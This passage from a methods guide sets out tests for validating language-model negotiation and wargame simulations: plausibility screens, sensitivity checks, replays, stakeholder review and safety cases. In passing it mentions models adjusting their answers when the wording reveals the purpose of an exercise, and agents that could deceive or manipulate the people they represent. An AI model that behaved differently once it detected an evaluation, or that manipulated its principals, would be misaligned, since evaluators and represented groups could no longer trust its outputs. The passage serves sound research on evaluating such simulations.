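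Replacing the language model with scripted parties also tests how much the model contributes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of AI providers, an evaluator, consumers, a regulator and funders, can run with simple rules in place of the model. If a stakeholder simulation gives much the same endings either way, they come from the rules and the scores rather than the model.

### Unreadable replies

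The next test needs a first batch of real runs. The organiser counts the replies that the software could not read and recodes them in the way that would most weaken the conclusion. For example, every unreadable move becomes a concession if the finding is that the parties rarely agree, or a refusal if the finding is that they usually agree. The result fails the test if this recoding changes the conclusion.

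The organiser has to repair the software before comparing anything, because faults can reverse the result. Suppose the barrier talks end in agreement in 41 of 50 runs without a veto and in 46 of 50 with one, which suggests that the veto helps. Suppose also that seven of the runs without a veto broke down because of unreadable replies, and none of the runs with a veto did. If all seven had ended in agreement, the rate without a veto would have been 48 in 50, and the veto would seem to do harm.

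Three of Andric's batches, all with heavy reasoning, failed this test. At Gemini's highest reasoning level, its replies broke the required format so badly that Andric excluded that level from the comparison. Organisers who increase the reasoning level should therefore count the unreadable replies again. The recoded figures are only limits, because the other agents could not respond to the imagined concession.

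### When endings are too uniform to be believable

Andric's *plausibility screen* is based on the observation that no documented kind of multi-party bargaining between people always ends the same way. A simulation fails the screen if nearly all its runs end without agreement or if nearly all end in compromise. A small batch of runs can look uniform by chance, so the screen uses a lower confidence bound on the rate of the most common ending instead of the observed rate.

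When all *n* runs end the same way, the calculation is short. Let *p* be the true rate of that ending. The Wilson lower bound is the lowest *p* for which the observed rate, here 1, lies no more than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that *p* itself implies:

1 − *p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives 1 − *p* = 1.96² × *p*/*n*, and therefore

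*p* = *n*/(*n* + 1.96²)

| Identical endings | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.57 |
| 15 of 15 | 0.80 |
| 35 of 35 | 0.90 |
| 135 of 135 | 0.97 |

Each of Andric's batches had 15 runs, and 135 is the total number of runs with reasoning but no notebook. A longer version of the formula covers batches in which a few runs end differently from the rest. Of Gemini's 45 runs with the notebook, 42 ended in compromise, which gives a lower bound of 0.82 on the compromise rate. The runs with the notebook therefore also fail the screen, because they end in compromise too often.

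The pooled figure is an average over three models and three disputes, and each combination on its own still supports only 0.80. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so fifteen copies of one run at temperature zero count as a single observation. Andric avoided such duplicates by varying conditions such as the amount of outside attention on the talks. GPT-5.2's agents with reasoning received 12 different levels of attention across 15 runs and made the same sequence of moves every time.

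As a human baseline, Andric cites research in which negotiated rulemakings reached full consensus about a third of the time and fewer than half of experimental negotiations ended in impasse. In the ultimatum game, people rejected about 16% of offers on average. If two-thirds of comparable talks ended without consensus, a realistic simulation would produce 15 runs in a row without consensus only about 0.2% of the time.

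The comparison is loose. An ultimatum game has two players and one offer. Agencies presumably choose rulemakings that they hope to settle, so the one-third figure leaves out disputes that seemed too hard to negotiate. Parties may also be less willing to settle when an authority will decide anyway. If the true failure rate for a very bitter dispute were 90%, 15 failures in a row would happen about 21% of the time, and it would take around 35 in a row to look suspicious. Andric therefore uses the human figures to reject a simulation only when nearly every run ends the same way, not when the rate is merely high.

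An organiser can apply the same rule by setting a ceiling in advance, such as 0.90, and rejecting the set-up if the lower bound for any kind of ending exceeds it. The organiser needs to list the feasible deals first, because uniform endings may be correct when no deal or only one is feasible. Passing the screen proves little, since software that chose between agreement and failure by coin toss would also pass.

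### Changing one thing at a time

The fifth test repeats the simulation with a different moderator, then a different speaking order, different wording and a different language model. It detects conclusions that depend on the organiser's choices. In the Bt and boar trial, for example, the preferred options varied with the moderator, and League and Dawson's simulated border dispute turned nuclear only in the version that gave one side an explicit goal of prevailing.

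Agreement rates will nearly always differ a little between versions, so the organiser needs a stricter definition of failure than a change in the numbers. A good one is that the main conclusion no longer holds, perhaps because another deal takes the lead or the veto stops helping consumers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* used this kind of criterion to check whether the order of its results depended on which of three families of models ran the actors. With 30 runs in each version, two agreement rates near 50% can differ by about 25 percentage points through chance alone. With 100 runs in each, they can differ by about 14 points. A small batch can therefore reveal that a conclusion collapses, but is not enough to show that it is stable.

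The test should also vary the rule that classifies the endings. This requires no new runs, because the software can relabel the stored ones. Andric tried nine combinations of cut-offs for consensus and compromise, and none altered the conclusions. The below-threshold acceptance rate can also be calculated from the stored runs, and rescoring the options on copies of the conversation will show whether the parties' interests have drifted.

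Wording can also reveal the purpose of the exercise, and a model may then adjust its answers, as Wang and colleagues warned. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* audited its design against a checklist that includes this problem. The prompts for its AI companies didn't describe the regulator's interventions, so an agent could learn of one only through its effects. An organiser testing a veto could ask a copy of each agent what the exercise is for, and rewrite the briefs if the copies answer that it is about vetoes.

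### Replaying a past negotiation

To test whether the simulation resembles a real negotiation, the organiser can take one that has already ended, give the agents what the parties knew at the start, and count how often the runs reach the real outcome. None of the earlier tests shows this resemblance.

The test must use a negotiation whose outcome is not in the model's training data. The safest choice is one that finished after those data were collected, or one whose result never became public. The organiser can check for leaks by asking the model, without a brief, how the dispute ended, or by deleting a term from the final agreement and asking the model to fill the gap. If the model reproduces the exact term, it has memorised the agreement. In a similar test that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 exactly reproduced missing answer options from benchmark questions in 57% of cases. The briefs may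 also reveal the outcome if the person writing them knows what each party eventually conceded, so they should draw only on documents older than the talks.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) applies this idea to public policy. It reconstructs the actors from the public record, scores them against their documented actions, and estimates how much leaked knowledge could have helped. It also reports every score beside a trivial baseline, a comparison that is easy to forget and often makes the scores look less impressive.

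The Bt trial shows why the baseline matters. The agents' leading deal matched the players' final agreement on five of six issues. Always picking the middle option would have matched three, and random guessing would have matched two on average. The players had also started from the agents' deal, so five out of six overstates how well the agents would have done on their own. A replay fails if the simulation does no better than such guesses, or if the real outcome never appears in a large batch of runs.

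One successful replay is encouraging but isn't enough to justify putting a percentage on a prediction. Suppose a simulation gives its predicted outcome a probability of 80% in each of ten past negotiations, and is right in eight. A method that was right only half the time would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Ten replays are barely enough to distinguish a good simulation from such a method, and few organisers will find ten suitable negotiations about pesticides. Repeated procedures, such as the parliamentary committees that Arnold's team plans to simulate, are more promising.

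If no past case exists, the organiser could have people negotiate from the same briefs. Andric thinks matched human runs could turn the screen into a real validation. *Human vs. Machine* made such a comparison in its wargame, using teams of experts.

### Showing it to the people concerned

The last test is to let real members of each group read their own agent's brief and some of its transcripts. They should see the brief before the main runs, because correcting a red line afterwards means repeating those runs. Each group should see only its own brief, because the thresholds would be useful to its opponents. Two or three readers from different parts of a group are better than one official spokesperson, who may describe the organisation's policy and leave out its internal disagreements.

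The readers should say which demand is missing, which concession they could never defend to their members, what they would have needed in return, and who would have to approve a deal. This is more useful than asking them "Does this sound like you?", because a language model can imitate a farmer's tone while conceding too much. NSI concluded from its Arctic wargame that more realistic behaviour requires institutional constraints and leadership dynamics, and that a credible AI adversary needs a transparent decision logic. A farmers' representative who has to call a vote of the membership can't accept an offer on the spot, and an agent whose brief omits this will negotiate too quickly.

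The organiser should draw the transcripts at random rather than choose them. If one in five contains a concession that no real member would make, a random sample of five has a 67% chance of including at least one such transcript, and a sample of ten has an 89% chance. Readers should also read to the end, because a convincing opening is weak evidence that the rest is realistic. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's rating for human-likeness fell from 51% after three turns to 13.3% after 20. The simulation fails if readers notice that a red line is missing or reject the concession on which the leading deal depends.

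### The argument for a safety case

Matlin and Riedl would require much more than a series of tests. They argue in *Position* that open-ended wargames run with language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, supported by evidence that an outsider can check.

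Language models are attractive for simulations because one model can play the parties, invent new developments, judge whether an action succeeded and summarise the lessons. But Matlin and Riedl argue that the model's text then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulated world, so nothing independent can correct a mistake. They add that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these conditions. They consider wargames suitable today for stress-testing AI agents that influence decisions, though passing such a test would not amount to a safety case either. Their position is stricter than that of *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (2025), in which Matlin and nine colleagues offered practical recommendations for deploying AI in such games.

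Matlin and Riedl name five ways these games fail, which don't all apply equally to stakeholder negotiations. Two concern adjudication, or deciding what an action led to. The reasons for a ruling may be impossible to trace, or the rulings may drive the escalation. A scored negotiation largely avoids both problems because software adds up the points and counts the votes. Both become risks again once a model also decides whether the monitoring worked or how the public reacted.

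*Role collapse* is more serious because the parties stop being distinct actors, as may have happened in the Longaví simulation when the state agency came to oppose its own reservoir. A *failure of strategic imagination* would leave the organiser unprepared if a real party made a move that no agent had made. Scores and fixed rules do not prevent this second failure, and a fixed list of options makes it more likely.

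*Decision laundering* may be the hardest of the five to catch, because it can happen even when the software works perfectly. A ministry that already wants a certain barrier could set the thresholds so that only this barrier is feasible, run the agents a hundred times and present the result as an independent finding. This can also happen without dishonesty. An official who sincerely believes the conservationists will settle for little will give them a low threshold, and the percentage the simulation reports will reflect that belief. The best protection is to publish the thresholds, their sources and the results under other plausible thresholds.

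*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a template that an organiser could adapt, although it is for real deployments of several AI agents. Its headings are the hazard, the claims, the evidence, the defeaters and the monitoring obligations. *Defeaters* are facts that would undermine a claim. For the Bt dispute, a short version might read:

- **Hazard:** the authority drops labelling because the agents agreed to a deal without it.
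- **Claim:** a consumer representative would find such a mistake before the decision.
- **Evidence:** representatives from two consumer organisations read the brief and ten random transcripts.
- **Defeaters:** the representatives had an hour for the whole task, or the leading deal changes when the consumer moderates.
- **Monitoring:** the authority compares the deal with the responses to its public consultation, and records every difference.

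The template requires a new assessment whenever the model, the prompts, the rules or the available resources change. This is a burden with commercial models, which developers update or withdraw, so the organiser should record the exact version. *Institutional Red-Teaming* also approves a rule only if the rates of collapse and exploitation stay below limits stated beforehand. It warns that only its procedure, not its figures, will transfer to another deployment.

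A safety case can make a simulation seem more credible than the evidence justifies, because a minister may be impressed by a long, structured document. It helps if the person who checks the safety case did not build the simulation and has the authority to reject it.

### Low stakes and human review

A full safety case would be excessive for many uses. Auditing a list of discussion points would take far more work than crossing out the silly ones. Strictly speaking, even a list of questions informs policy, but Matlin and Riedl's demand is most convincing when an unchecked result could change a decision.

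The alternatives to a simulation have flaws too. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that conventional wargames are costly and tend to drift towards the worst case. Their starting story can also decide the result. If one army begins fully mobilised and the other out of position, the mobilised side will always win. Yet people don't usually demand a safety case for a role-play, even when its scenario is bad. An organiser with a language model can cheaply draft ten different starting stories and let people play through several of them.

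In a more basic objection to AI players, Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional designers care more about how players reach decisions than about who wins. People bring grudges, preferences and bad memories to a game, and these help it resemble real decisions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in War on the Rocks, call it a category error to regard games played entirely by language models as wargaming, because such games are used to find the best strategy, while the purpose of wargaming is to study human thinking. They do see a place for AI tools in helping to collect data from people.

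The objection is strong against using a hundred automated runs as evidence about farmers. An organiser can write a grudge into a brief and shorten an agent's memory, but the simulation then shows the effects of the grudge the organiser imagined. The objection is much weaker against rehearsal, where a real negotiator does the thinking and the agent pushes back. Cohen's prediction that language models will never play as a professional does also goes further than the evidence supports. An organiser can test some of Cohen's worries, such as whether an agent keeps a secret.

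Human review justifies low-stakes use only if the reviewers know the dispute, have time to read the result and are free to reject it. To catch omissions, they should write their own list of issues before they see the simulated one.

### An accurate imitation has no mandate

Even a simulation that passed every test would only predict what consumers would say. The authority would still need their consent, just as a doctor has to ask a patient before operating, even when certain the patient will accept.

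Better models can't close this gap and may widen it, because an authority that can simulate a group accurately and inexpensively has more reason to skip the consultation. A group that dislikes what its human representative signed can protest, elect another or refuse to cooperate. The consumers can't dismiss an agent that the authority wrote, and they may never learn that it was used to represent them.

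Human representatives often have weak mandates too. A consumer organisation may have few members, and parties such as wild boar or future generations can't authorise anyone to speak for them. A human campaigner for such a party still adds accountability, because the campaigner works in public under their own name, answers to an organisation, and can lose credibility by conceding too much. Somebody can give an agent similar accountability by adopting its arguments and taking responsibility for them, but that person is then the representative, with the agent as an assistant.

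The case is different when people authorise the agent that represents them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a participant's survey answers and interview transcript. If participants understood what an agent would do with this material, could correct it and could withdraw, the agent would be closer to a delegate with instructions. It would still speak only for those participants, not for every consumer. Agents could also influence the people they are supposed to serve. In an experiment with both people and agents, the same project instructed the agents not to deceive or manipulate anyone, for example by inventing a celebrity endorsement.

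An organiser should never count a simulated vote towards the consent the procedure requires. If an agent simulating an absent group produces objections, the organiser should attribute them to the simulation in the minutes.

### Which tests each use must pass

| Test | Finding issues and options | Rehearsal | Forecasting | Standing in for absent parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the feasible deals | Not needed | If the agents have scores | Required | Required |
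| Run scripted negotiators | Not needed | If the rehearsal includes closing a deal | Required | Required |
| Count and recode unreadable replies | Count only | Count only | Required | Required |
| Plausibility screen | Not needed | If the rehearsal includes closing a deal | Required | Required |
| Change the moderator, order, wording and model | Wording and model, to collect more ideas | Wording and model, to vary the opponent | All four | All four |
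| Check for bad acceptances and drift | Not needed | Required | Required | Required |
| Replay past negotiations | Not needed | Not needed | Many, against a simple guess | Many, with the same group taking part |
| Review by members of the group | Somebody who knows the dispute reads the list | A member reads each brief and a few transcripts | Briefs and random transcripts | Briefs and random transcripts, with power to correct them |
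| Auditable safety case | Not needed | Not needed if people review the lessons | Required | Required |
| Mandate from the group | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed for the forecast, but a forecast is not consent | Required, and no test of the simulation can supply it |
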